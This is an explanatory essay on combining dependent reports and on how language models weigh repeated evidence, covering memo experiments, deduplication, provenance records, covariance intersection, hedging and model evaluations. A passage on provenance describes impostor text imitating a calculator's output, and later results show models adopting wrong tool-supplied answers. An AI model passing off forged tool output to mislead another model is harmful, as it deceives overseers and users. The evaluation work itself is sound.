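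If GPT-5.1 never altered a true claim, then its decision to leave a claim unchanged would be evidence for the claim, with a likelihood ratio of about 27:1 at its first correction rate but only 1.1:1 at its second. An aggregator that treats a model's summary as a second opinion should therefore give little weight to the model's lack of objection to a claim it repeats, unless someone had asked the model to check the claim.

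### An experiment with company memos

Bara tested the effect of repeated reports with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies and estimated each company's total. Each memo gave one division's revenue, a second division's as a percentage of the first's, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total itself.

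The companies were fictional so that the model couldn't know the answers from its training. Their true revenues averaged 500, with a standard deviation of 100. The figures in each memo added up to a total that differed from the true revenue by a random error with a standard deviation of 50. All readings of the same memo shared this error, and the model added its own mistakes.

One aggregator treated all readings as independent. Another was given information about which readings came from the same memo and discounted them with the effective-number formula. Bara set the error variances for both using 100 companies excluded from the main test. Bara measured coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true revenue, which should be close to 95%.

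In the first test, every reading for a company came from one memo. As the number of readings rose from 1 to 32, the coverage of the aggregator that assumed independence fell from 94.0% to 26.3%. Bara's figures imply that its stated standard deviation fell from about 66 to 15, while its typical error rose from about 63 to 84. The extra readings made its estimates less accurate as well as more confident, because it gave less and less weight to the prior. The aggregator that accounted for the shared memo kept its coverage between 85% and 94%.

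The second test kept the number of readings at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, coverage was 40% for the aggregator that assumed independence and 86% for the other aggregator. With 16 separate memos, where the independence assumption was correct, both had 92.7% coverage and almost identical accuracy. So the overconfidence came from the shared memo rather than the number of reports.

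The better aggregator's coverage still fell short of 95% in the first test because it assumed that the model's mistakes were independent across readings, when the model tended to repeat them. If the mistakes had been independent, averaging 32 readings would have cut the error variance from about 7,600 to 2,700. It actually fell only from about 9,200 to 7,500. An aggregator that used Bara's estimate of 0.72 for the correlation between mistakes, which came from the 100 separate companies, had coverage between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of readings. Bara decided to test this version only after seeing the simpler one fail, but didn't use the main test to set the correlation.

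The exact figures apply to one small model and one kind of memo. Bara traced part of the model's trouble to unreliable arithmetic, and a stronger model might make no mistakes. But its readings would then be identical and all contain the memo's error, so treating them as independent would still cause overconfidence.

### Similar wording and shared ancestry

A system that doesn't know where its reports came from may try to infer their origins from the wording, by grouping similar texts and counting each group once. Bara tested a common form of this, called deduplication. A program turns the explanation in each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups reports whose numbers are close enough.

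The program received four reports on each of 200 companies, either all based on one memo or each based on a separate memo. Bara then replaced the model's explanations with standard text, in either similar or varied wording, without changing the estimates. An earlier version had the model write in different styles, but this also changed the accuracy of its estimates.

An ideal program would have found one group when the reports shared a memo and four when they didn't. But using four memos instead of one raised the average number of groups by only 0.040, which is consistent with no effect. Using varied instead of similar wording raised it by 1.425. When the four reports shared a memo, varied wording alone lowered the coverage of the resulting estimates by 12.5 percentage points.

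A different similarity threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. At the threshold Bara chose beforehand, the program wrongly merged 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording. It also wrongly separated 85% of the pairs that came from one memo but had varied wording. At every possible threshold, at least one of these error rates was 85% or higher.

Bara designed the wording to mislead the program, so these rates don't show how often deduplication fails in ordinary use. Wording can still be useful evidence despite the two-report proof. For example, two articles with the same unusual misspelling probably have a common origin. But natural rewriting can also defeat checks based on wording. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a test that looked for new names and quotations recognized only 17% of natural reports derived from the same source.

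### What provenance records can establish

An aggregator with a complete provenance record can tell which reports share an origin without guessing from the wording. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, generated transcripts in which each report either introduced a new observation or passed on an earlier one. The transcripts showed which earlier reports each report drew on and how accurate the sources had been in the past. A simple program that read only these transcripts could calculate the correct probability in all 16,800 cases by counting each observation once, however many reports repeated it.

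The record has to identify which observations are distinct and who made each one. Suppose a laboratory has been right in three of its four past tests, and every level of reliability seemed equally likely before those tests. With a prior of 50%, one positive result from this laboratory justifies a probability of 67%. By the method of Huang and colleagues, a second positive result on a new sample raises this to 77% if it comes from the same laboratory and to 80% if it comes from another with the same record. The increase is smaller for the same laboratory because if it is less reliable than it seems, both results are less trustworthy.

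If part of the record is missing, several sets of observations may fit the same reports. A system can also have the record and fail to use it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that some models could identify which medical papers came from the same trial when asked directly, but still gave them too much weight as separate evidence.

When the sources are AI agents, it is useful to record which agents read each other's answers. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that a given share of votes may reflect many separate judgments or one confident mistake that spread through the group. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, compare how agents depend on one another in a group that has communicated and in a matched group that has not. This comparison can show how much of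 the agreement came from communication, but agents that never communicated may still share mistakes from their training.

An aggregator can use a record of who used what to prove that two reports share an origin. But even a complete record can't prove that their errors are independent, because the errors may have a hidden common cause. Bara notes that separate datasets may sample the same population and separate sensors may share environmental noise. The two reservoir gauges would have separate records even if one surveyor had set both from a faulty reference mark.

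A record of which reports share an origin also doesn't determine how much to discount them. In Bara's experiment, the aggregator had exact information about which readings shared a memo, but it also needed the correlation between the model's mistakes. Without a measurement of that correlation, an aggregator may be unable to tell whether ten reports that share an origin are worth one independent report or three.

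Records can also be false, because sources have a reason to hide what they copied if independent reports carry more weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, distinguish the origin a text claims, its position in a conversation (such as a tool's output or a user's message), and an origin verified outside the text. They prove that a model can't reliably identify an origin from text that an impostor could have written. For example, a model that trusts anything that looks like a calculator's output will also trust an imitation of that output.

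A tool can prove that it sent a report by attaching a code computed from the report and a secret key. A separate program can check the code before the model reads the report. The code doesn't prove that the report is true or that the tool didn't rely on the same data as another source. Colluding sources are harder to catch, because they can agree on a false story without copying each other's text.

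Some honest sources also have good reason to keep their records private. A journalist may want to show that two accounts came from different people without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography might let someone prove that two sets of origins don't overlap without revealing what they are, but leaves the design of such a system as an open problem.

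## Hedging and the arguments for it

An aggregator might hedge because its sources overstate their evidence, because the degree of dependence between them is unknown, or because overconfidence would do more harm than excessive caution. It can correct overstated reports before pooling them and allow for unknown dependence while pooling. If the only concern is the harm from being wrong, it isn't obvious that the probability should change at all.

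Whether an answer counts as hedged also depends on what it is compared with. If ten sources all report 70% and the prior is 50%, an answer of 85% is far more cautious than the 99.98% that comes from adding their updates, but more extreme than their average of 70%.

### Sources that overstate their evidence

In an earlier example, two sources had separate evidence for 60% but both reported 80%, and the right extremizing factor was about 0.6. An aggregator that knows these sources exaggerate does better to correct each source than to hedge the pooled answer, because shrinking the pooled answer by a fixed factor would also weaken the reports of sources that don't exaggerate. It can treat every 80% from these sources as 60% and then add the updates as usual. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) describes a general version of this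 correction, which replaces a source's report with how often the event happens when the source gives that report.

A source can also be too extreme because it has already extremized, like the two analysts who each expected the other to agree and so reported 94% when their own evidence supported 80%. If their evidence is separate, the aggregator only has to average the reports. If both analysts read the same document, the right answer is 80%, so the aggregator should halve the average update.

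The reports alone don't show which correction to make. An analyst who had read two independent documents, each supporting 80%, would also report 94%, and that update would need no correction. Sources should therefore report what their own evidence supports, without adjusting for what others may know, or at least state any adjustment they make.

### Calibrated sources with shared evidence

Hedging below the average can be right even when every source is calibrated. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two experts estimate the chance that the next borrower will default on a loan. Like Ahmed and Beatrice with their coin, both start out considering every default rate equally likely, which has the same effect on their estimates as counting one default and one repayment in advance. Each then sees the outcomes of two past loans, one of which they share. The first expert reports 75%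 and the second reports 50%.

The first expert must have seen two defaults, because (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) is 75%. This means the loan they have in common ended in default, and the second expert's other borrower repaid. The three loans include two defaults, so the right answer is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%. This is closer to the 50% prior than the average of the reports, 62.5%, is.

The average contains two errors that pull in opposite directions. The counts below include the one default and one repayment that represent the prior.

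| Method | Defaults | Loans | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the reports (counts the prior and the shared loan twice) | 5 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Count the prior once and the shared loan twice | 4 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Count everything once | 3 | 5 | 60% |

Counting the prior twice pulls the average towards 50%, which is the usual reason to extremize, but here counting the shared default twice pushes it away from 50% by more. If the second expert had also reported 75%, all three borrowers would have defaulted, and the right answer would be 80%, which is more extreme than the 75% average.

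Hedging is appropriate in more cases when the experts' data overlap more. Another of their examples concerns whether a new product will make a profit. The data are normally distributed, the prior is 18.8%, and one expert reports 36%. By their formulas, if the experts have separate data, the best forecast is less extreme than the average probability when the second expert reports between about 2% and 15%. If the experts share half their data, the upper end of that range rises to about 18%.

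Part of this range results from comparing the best forecast with an average of probabilities instead of log-odds. If the second expert reports 10% on separate data, the average probability is 23% and the best forecast is 20.9%, which looks like hedging. But averaging the log-odds gives 20.0%, so an aggregator starting from that average would need to extremize slightly. In the loan example, however, the right answer of 60% is less extreme than both averages.

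Lichtendahl and colleagues also tested their approach on about a million home loans and 73,000 used cars. Three machine-learning models predicted which loans would default and which cars would be defective. The best rule was more extreme than the average prediction about 80% of the time and less extreme about 20% of the time. It improved on other methods only slightly. On the loans, its logarithmic loss was 0.2327, compared with 0.2347 for the plain average and 0.2329 for a simpler rule that rescales log-odds. The researchers chose one of the rule's settings based on how well it performed on the test data, which would have helped it a little.

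Even complete overlap between sources does not usually justify an answer less extreme than their average. In one general formula for interchangeable experts, the total weight on the reports equals the effective number of sources. This number falls to 1 when the experts have identical information, which gives the plain average. An aggregator generally needs another reason to give a less extreme answer, such as evidence that the sources exaggerate.

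### Averaging over possible copying

An aggregator that doesn't know whether its sources are independent can still estimate how likely that is. In the earlier example of two agreeing sources that are each right 70% of the time, the correct probability is 70% if the second copied the first and 84.5% if they judged independently. Suppose the aggregator considered copying and independence equally likely before it saw the reports. Averaging the two probabilities would give about 77%, but this ignores the fact that agreement makes copying more likely.

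Because copies always agree and independent sources of this kind agree only 58% of the time, seeing them agree raises the probability of copying from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.58), or 63%. Weighting the two answers accordingly gives

0.63 × 70% + 0.37 × 84.5% = 75%

This is nearer the cautious figure, although the aggregator has not added any margin for safety.

The effect is much stronger with more sources. Ten independent sources with 70% accuracy would all agree less than 3% of the time. If the aggregator started with even chances that all ten were copies or all were independent, their agreement raises the probability of copying to 97%, and the shared answer is 71% likely to be correct. With only a 10% starting chance of copying, that figure is 76%, still far below the 99.98% that comes from adding the updates as if the sources were independent.

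The same model gives a strange result when nine sources say "true" and one says "false". They can't all be copies of one another, so under the model they must be independent, and the dissenting report raises the probability from 71% to 99.9%. This happens because the model allows only complete copying or none. If nine of the sources were copies and the tenth was independent, there would be only two separate judgments, which would cancel, and the right answer would be 50%. A useful model also has to include partial copying.

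An aggregator that doesn't know how strongly numerical estimates depend on each other can average over the possibilities. In *A Bayesian Approach to Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, Weng and Djurić (2013) assign a prior distribution to the unknown correlation between two sensors' errors and calculate the estimate with the lowest expected squared error. In their simulations, this beat covariance intersection, a popular method that makes no assumption about the correlation. The advantage depends on having a reasonable prior for the correlation, which may be hard to find for a new set of sources.

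### Rules for unknown dependence

Covariance intersection comes from engineering, where networks of sensors often lose track of who measured what. A car may send its estimate of a pedestrian's position to a second car, which combines it with other data and sends the result back. If the first car treats the result as new, it counts its own measurement twice. For two estimates of one quantity, with error variances v₁ and v₂, covariance intersection calculates the combined variance as

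1/v = ω/v₁ + (1 − ω)/v₂

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make v as small as possible. If the errors were independent, the correct formula would be 1/v = 1/v₁ + 1/v₂.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) explains that the method's stated uncertainty will not be smaller than the true uncertainty, whatever the correlation between the errors, provided that neither source has understated its own. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* (Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues) proves that no method can guarantee a tighter bound for two estimates whose correlation is completely unknown. Tighter bounds may be possible with three or more estimates.

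The guarantee can require a much larger variance. If two estimates each have a variance of 1 and their errors are independent, combining them could reduce the variance to 0.5, but covariance intersection leaves it at 1. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) attributes the difference to not knowing the correlation. If the variances are 1 and 4, covariance intersection uses only the first estimate.

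Covariance intersection does better when each source is accurate about something different. Suppose one sensor locates a car with an error variance of 1 along the road and 100 across it, and a second sensor has the reverse. The method gives a variance of about 2 in both directions. This is a large improvement on either sensor alone, although a variance of about 1 would be possible if the errors were known to be independent.

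Knowing even part of the dependence helps. If two estimates each have a variance of 1, and half of that variance comes from errors known to be independent, averaging reduces the independent half from 0.5 to 0.25. The other half stays at 0.5 in the worst case, so the variance of the average is at most 0.75 instead of 1. Shao and colleagues mention split covariance intersection, which separates the errors in this way. A provenance record could supply some of the information this method needs.

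*Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) classifies covariance intersection as a special case of the logarithmic pool, with weights chosen to minimize the stated uncertainty. For a yes-or-no claim, a logarithmic pool turns ten reports of 70% into 70%, whether or not the reports are independent. The paper also warns that if any source is overconfident, the pooled estimate will very likely be overconfident too. One method it describes addresses this with weights that add up to less than 1, which corresponds to an extremizing factor below 1.

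Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, developed the cautious rule for a different representation of evidence, in which a source can leave some of its belief uncommitted. A source might put 0.6 on a claim being true and leave 0.4 uncommitted, without giving the claim a 40% chance of being false. If two such sources have separate evidence, the standard method, Dempster's rule, multiplies the uncommitted amounts, which leaves 0.16 uncommitted and puts 0.84 on the claim. The cautious rule keeps the smaller uncommitted amount, so the belief stays at 0.6. If the second source had put only 0.3 on the claim, Dempster's rule would give 0.72 and the cautious rule would still give 0.6.

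Under the cautious rule, neither repeating a report nor changing the order in which reports arrive affects the result, whereas order can change a running average. The cautious rule is therefore convenient for agents that keep passing messages to one another. But because it keeps the strongest evidence on each side, one source that exaggerates can determine the answer. Denœux intended the rule for sources that are reliable but may overlap.

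De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) that the best protection against unknown dependence between sources is sometimes to ignore one of them entirely. In their example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, while a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Nobody has studied how often the two symptoms occur together.

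Treating every patient who has a cough is worth 8.5 on average, however the symptoms are related. If the symptoms were independent given the disease, the best policy would be to treat everyone except patients who have a fever and no cough, which would be worth 8.75. If the symptoms were related in the least favorable way, that same policy would be worth only 7.5. For any problem with two possible states and two possible actions, de Oliveira and colleagues prove that no policy has a higher worst-case value than relying on the best single source. With more actions, a second source may help. If there were also a flu treatment with matching payoffs, the safest policy would be to decide on the Covid treatment by cough and the flu treatment by fever.

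### What each mistake costs

In that example, assuming independence gains 0.25 if the assumption is right and can lose 1 if it is wrong. A similar imbalance appears in some scoring rules. Suppose ten sources with 70% accuracy agree, and the aggregator must answer either 70%, as if they were copies, or 99.98%, as if they were independent. These are the expected losses from choosing wrongly, compared with giving the correct answer:

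| Mistake | Added logarithmic loss | Added Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Treating copies as independent | 1.93 | 0.090 |
| Treating independent reports as copies | 0.35 | 0.090 |

The Brier score penalizes both mistakes equally, so the aggregator should answer 99.98% if independence is more likely than not. Under the logarithmic score, it should give that answer only if independence is at least 84% likely. In both cases, the probability of independence must take into account the sources' agreement, which is itself evidence about whether they copied.

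Bara's experiment with company memos shows how large the logarithmic penalty can be in practice. With 32 readings of one memo, the average logarithmic loss was 18.63 for the aggregator that assumed the readings were independent and 5.81 for the one that allowed for the shared memo.

These figures are a good reason to avoid 99.98%, but they don't justify retreating all the way to 70%. An answer of 88% adds about 0.12 to the expected logarithmic loss whether the sources are copies or independent, which is about a third of what 70% adds when they are independent.

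An aggregator that can estimate the probability of copying doesn't need this compromise. Both scores favor averaging over the possibilities, which gives, for example, 75% for the two agreeing sources. The choice of score matters more when comparing imperfect methods because, as Satopää and colleagues point out, one method may do better than another under one such score but worse under a different one.

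### Leaving caution to the decision

When one kind of mistake costs more than another, hedging the probability is an unreliable way to protect the person making the decision. Suppose a pipe has a 1% prior chance of leaking, and the evidence raises this to 15%. Shutting the pipe down costs $10,000, and leaving a leak alone costs $100,000, so the operator should shut it down if the chance of a leak exceeds 10%. An assistant that cautiously hedges its answer to 8% would lead the operator to take the riskier option of keeping the pipe running, which has an expected cost of $15,000 instead of $10,000.

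Another person might be deciding whether to spend $50,000 on digging up the same pipe, which would make sense only if the chance of a leak exceeded 50%. Both people can compare an accurate estimate of 15% with their own threshold. If the assistant adjusts the estimate to suit one decision, it may mislead someone facing the other.

The same reasoning distinguishes hedges that make a probability more accurate from those that only make it less extreme. Suppose an aggregator has seen ten agreeing reports and still thinks there is a 5% chance that they are all copies of one. Accounting for that possibility improves its estimate by lowering it from 99.98% to 98.5%. Lowering it further to be safe would discard evidence that the aggregator has good reason to trust. Shao and colleagues found that telling language models to count each source only once can make their estimates worse when the reports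 are independent.

Routine hedging also makes an aggregator miscalibrated. In the example with even chances of copying, if an aggregator always answers 70% when two sources agree, the claim will be true 75% of the time. A reader with a long record of its answers could learn to correct them, but only if the aggregator hedged by the same amount each time. A reader who sees only one answer can't tell whether 70% was hedged down from a higher estimate.

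Hedging does more damage when several parts of a system do it. Suppose the evidence supports 95% and the prior is 50%. A program that summarizes documents multiplies the log-odds update by 0.7 to be safe and reports 89%. A sub-agent reads the summary, makes the same adjustment, and reports 81%. The orchestrating program adjusts again and reports 73% to the user. If the user has heard that AI systems are overconfident and applies a similar discount, the final figure is 67%. Together, the four adjustments remove about three quarters of the original update.

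Nobody at the end of this chain can recover the 95% without knowing the size of every adjustment. It is safer for each part of the system to report its best estimate of the probability, correcting only for problems it has identified. For example, the sub-agent may detect that a document overstates its findings, while the orchestrator may detect that two sub-agents read the same document. If each part records the reason for its corrections, the next part can avoid repeating them.

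## How language models weigh several reports

A model can't report its best estimate unless it has weighed the evidence correctly. This is easiest to check when the prompt contains every number needed for the calculation. In late October 2026, Shao and colleagues tested four commercial models this way: Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI.

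### When the prompt states the dependence

The cases use the researchers' model of yes-or-no reports described earlier. Two sources each give three reports on a hidden state, which is either 0 or 1, and each report is right 65% of the time. The prior probability that the state is 1 is 25%, 50% or 75%. The dependence between reports from the same source is 0 (independent errors), 0.3, 0.6 or 1 (identical reports). The prompt includes all these numbers, an explanation of how the errors arise and the six reports with their sources, so Bayes' rule gives one exact answer. Each model answered 2,976 cases, 744 at each level of dependence.

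Suppose the prior is 50% and the dependence is 0.3. All three reports from the first source are 1, and the second source's reports split two to one in favor of 1. Under the exact weights given earlier, the first source's reports count as 1.70 independent reports and the second's count as 1, and the total of 2.70 gives a probability of 84%. A model that counted all six reports in full would output 92%.

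Opus came within 0.001 of the exact probability in 2,974 of the 2,976 cases, and Sol in 2,975. Haiku did so in only 1,114. Luna's most common answer, in more than half of the cases, was simply the prior. The next table shows the average weight that each model gave to three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports:

| Dependence | Correct weight | Opus 5.5 | Sol | Haiku 5.5 | Luna |
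|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, including zero. It discounted them somewhat as the dependence rose to 0.6, but when the three reports were certain to be identical, it gave them 2.9 times the weight of one report, almost the full weight of three. With a 50% prior, one such report justifies a probability of 65%, but Haiku's weighting raises it to 86%. Luna gave the evidence too little weight, moving only about 28% as far from the prior as the researchers estimated it should.

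These differences may depend as much on how far the models worked through the problem before answering as on the models themselves. Opus and Sol ran with their reasoning modes on, at a low setting, while Haiku and Luna ran with theirs off. Haiku could still write out some steps before answering. When Shao and colleagues later told it not to, on 998 of the same cases, its average output fell from 189 tokens to 15, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75. Two older open-weight models given the same instruction, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, gave three identical reports the weight of 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones, respectively.

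In 240 cases, the researchers replaced one report with a copy or paraphrase of an earlier one and labeled it as such. Opus and Sol correctly gave the repeated report no extra weight, and they gave a new report from the same source exactly the right weight. Haiku's response to a new report was 1.2 to 2.8 times too large. Listing the reports by source instead of by order of arrival made little difference on average.

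When the prompt gives every parameter, a good score shows that a model can do the probability calculation. Assistants are seldom told the correlation, so Shao and colleagues repeated the 998 cases with the dependence described only as "low", "moderate", "high" or "very high", and without the error rates behind it. Opus matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, down from all 998 for both. Even these figures overstate how well the models handled the missing information, because in 276 of the cases the reports cancel out and the right answer is the prior at any level of dependence. If both models got all of those right, Opus matched only 43 of the other 722 and Sol 159.

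However, the prompt no longer determines an exact figure, so missing it is hardly a mistake, and both models kept roughly the right discount. At a dependence of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70. For a single source and a 50% prior, that raises the probability from 74% to 76%. Haiku and Luna showed no clear sign of adjusting the weight to the verbal description.

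### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested a precise version of this instruction, which told the model to use each source's earliest report, treat it as right 65% of the time and ignore that source's other two reports. All six reports stayed in the prompt. In the example above, if both sources' earliest reports were 1, following the instruction would give 78%. If the second source's dissenting report had arrived first, the two earliest reports would cancel and the answer would be 50%. The correct answer is 84% in either case.

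In the earlier comparison of rules, keeping only the first of the six reports does not raise the expected Brier score when the reports are fully dependent, but raises it by about 0.044 when they are all independent.

The table shows how much the instruction reduced the mean squared distance between each model's answers and the exact probability. Negative numbers mean the answers got worse.

| Dependence | Opus 5.5 | Sol | Haiku 5.5 | Luna |
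|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.044 | −0.044 | −0.030 | +0.014 |
| 0.3 | −0.023 | −0.023 | −0.007 | +0.002 |
| 0.6 | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.010 | +0.005 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.030 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol got worse because they followed the rule in every case, replacing their own correct calculations with a cruder one. Luna improved when the reports were independent, even though it almost never followed the rule in those cases. Its answer matched the rule's in 165 of the 744 independent cases, but in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior, which was the answer Luna gave most often anyway. Luna's smaller gains at the other levels could be chance.

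A single case makes this less puzzling. Take the example where the correct answer is 84% and the rule gives 78%. A model that would have said 84% loses accuracy by obeying. A model that would have said 50% gains a lot if the instruction nudges it to 65%, even though 65% is nowhere near what the rule prescribes. Shao and colleagues put this in a formula, with every term averaged over the cases:

error with the instruction = rule's error + (departure from the rule)² + 2 × departure × (rule's answer − exact answer)

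For Luna with independent reports, the first term is 0.044 and the second is 0.034. The third is −0.013, because Luna's departures from the rule tended to be towards the exact answer. The three terms add up to an error of 0.065, compared with 0.079 when Luna had no instruction. If Luna had followed the rule exactly, the error would have been 0.044.

Haiku mostly followed the rule, so the instruction helped only when the rule was more accurate than Haiku's uninstructed answers. As dependence rose from 0 to 1, Haiku's uninstructed error grew from 0.014 to 0.031, while the rule's error fell from 0.044 to zero. The instruction began to reduce Haiku's error at a dependence between 0.3 and 0.6. It reduced Qwen2.5's error at every level, by as much as 0.078 under full dependence, although only 169 of Qwen2.5's 2,976 answers matched the rule.

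So a developer who checks only whether a model follows the instruction could make the wrong decision about keeping it, because that check doesn't show whether the instruction improves the forecasts. A better check is to run the model with and without the instruction on questions with known outcomes and compare the Brier scores. The difference estimates how much the instruction helps, and the developer doesn't need to know how dependent the sources are or what the correct combined probability is.

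Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which reminded the model that copies add nothing and warned it against both over-counting and under-counting. The note did not raise any of the four models' error by more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence, but it also helped little. Under full dependence, it reduced Haiku's error by 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the count-once instruction.

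### Reports that compete with the model's own answer

The prompt in that test gave the prior as a number, so the models had no estimate of their own for the hidden state. In ordinary use, a model often has its own estimate of the answer before it reads any report. Kawada and Kellis studied this case in more than ten million trials with twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families.

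They first measured how probable each possible answer was to a model with only the question in the prompt. Then they added a message that proposed an answer, either as the output of a tool or as a remark by the user, and measured the probabilities again. In one of their examples, the question is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 137. They found that the change fits a simple law. For the log-odds between the proposed answer and any other,

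final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + push from the message

Under Bayes' rule, w is 1, because new evidence adds to the prior without erasing any of it. Kawada and Kellis measured w between 0.20 and 0.65 for nine models on arithmetic problems, and between 0.13 and 0.69 across 51 combinations of models with other kinds of problem.

Suppose a model's initial odds are 9 to 1 for 127 over 137, and the message is worth 3 to 1 in favor of 137. By Bayes' rule, the odds should still be 3 to 1 for 127 after the message. But if w is 0.4, the initial odds shrink to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, and the message changes the model's answer by moving the odds slightly in favor of 137.

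The source of the message affected both parts of the law. The models accepted a wrong answer more often when it came from a tool than when it came from a user, and they also gave their own initial view less weight. That weight, w, ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 after a user's remark and from 0 to 0.44 after a tool's output. One small Gemma model gave its initial view no weight after a tool's output.

An overconfident model could reasonably give up some of its initial confidence, since the benchmark of 1 assumes that its initial probabilities are accurate. But a fixed discount lowers confidence in well-founded opinions as well as in guesses. On problems that a model would otherwise have solved 76% of the time, a wrong answer close to the true one cut its success rate to 22%. On problems that it almost never solved, the same kind of wrong answer raised the rate from 0.4% to 16%, presumably because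 it showed roughly where the true answer was.

The models were most easily misled by their own usual mistakes. For each arithmetic problem, Kawada and Kellis found the wrong answer that a model gave most often when it worked alone, and compared it with other wrong answers about as far from the truth. Gemma 4 31B, one of the more skeptical models, accepted its usual mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their usual mistakes 99% of the time and the other wrong answers about 65% of the time.

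Bayes' rule recommends some of this, since a proposal that already seemed likely needs less support. In most of these problems, the model gave its usual mistake a higher probability than the truth before it saw any message. But where acceptance rates left room to measure the effect, the model favored its usual mistake more than that initial probability explains.

The larger problem is deciding how much weight to give such a message. Kawada and Kellis show that a Bayesian would ask how often the source makes this particular mistake. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time. If half of its errors on this problem are the answer 137, then its report of 137 favors that answer over 127 by 0.8 to 0.1, or 8 to 1. If only one error in a hundred is 137, the ratio is 400 to 1. A second copy of the same model will tend to make the first copy's mistakes, so its agreement on a tempting wrong answer is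 weaker evidence, as in the 8 to 1 case. A receiving model that gives each tool or agent a single level of trust will not account for this difference.

Kawada and Kellis also sent two messages in a row. For a Bayesian, independent messages add up in full and their order doesn't matter. When these models read the second message, they partly discounted what they believed after the first. If w is 0.4, the initial view keeps 40% of its weight after one message and 16% after two, and the first message keeps 40% of its effect after the second. The measurements roughly followed this pattern. A second, agreeing message added less than the first, and later messages counted for more than earlier ones.

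The smaller effect of a second report is poor protection against double counting because it comes from forgetting. It applies to independent reports as much as to dependent ones, and it gives extra weight to whatever the model read last. However, an identical second message had much less effect than a distinct one.

Being able to check a report didn't protect the models much either. In one set of trials, they had to choose true or false for each of several variables so that every condition on a list held. When asked to check a proposed solution, most models could tell that it broke a condition. But when they were given the same solution as a suggestion while solving the problem, all twelve adopted 93% to 100% of the suggestions they had rejected as checkers. In similar tests on science problems, most of the models wrote very little before answering. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which adopted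 93% of wrong suggestions on circuit and gene-sequence problems when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short, and 21% when it was long.

### Weight on the prior and weight on the evidence

Other tests, by contrast, seem to show that models update too little. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how much models updated with how much the models' own likelihoods implied they should. In an example about a person's favorite author, they measured how probable a model found "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as endings to a sentence, before and after the person mentioned a preference for social observers. They also measured how probable the model found that remark given each author as the person's favorite. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds between Shakespeare and Austen should equal the log of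 the likelihood ratio for the remark.

Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, the changes were smaller than Bayes' rule requires. The slope of actual against expected changes should be 1, but it was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the models listed in the results. The slope rose with model size in most families. In Llama 3, it went from 0.38 at about 1 billion parameters to 0.46 at 8 billion, and in Qwen 2.5 from 0.39 at 3 billion to 0.48 at 15 billion. The correlation between actual and expected changes also rose with size. Even in the best of these models, about a quarter of the changes went in the wrong direction.

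The models were small by current standards, and none had been trained to follow instructions. Imran and colleagues found lower slopes when the evidence was less probable text, so the low slopes may reflect the text's probability. Random error in the measured likelihoods could also have lowered them, since it would flatten a slope even for a model that updated perfectly. The study's finding of improvement with scale is better supported.

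Moving too little and discounting one's initial opinion sound like opposite faults, but they concern different terms in the same sum. A model's final log-odds can be written as

final log-odds = (weight on prior) × prior log-odds + (weight on evidence) × log-likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the prior and the evidence a weight of 1 each. Kawada and Kellis measured the weight on the prior, and Imran and colleagues tried to measure the weight on the evidence. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and the evidence is 27 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

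| Weight on prior | Weight on evidence | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 63% |

A single model can have both faults. They can partly hide each other, as in the last row, and the final probability alone won't reveal them. The settings also favored different faults. Kawada and Kellis's messages stated an answer outright, often with a tool's authority, while Imran and colleagues' remarks were indirect hints. In Shao and colleagues' test, the prior was an explicit number that Luna could fall back on copying.

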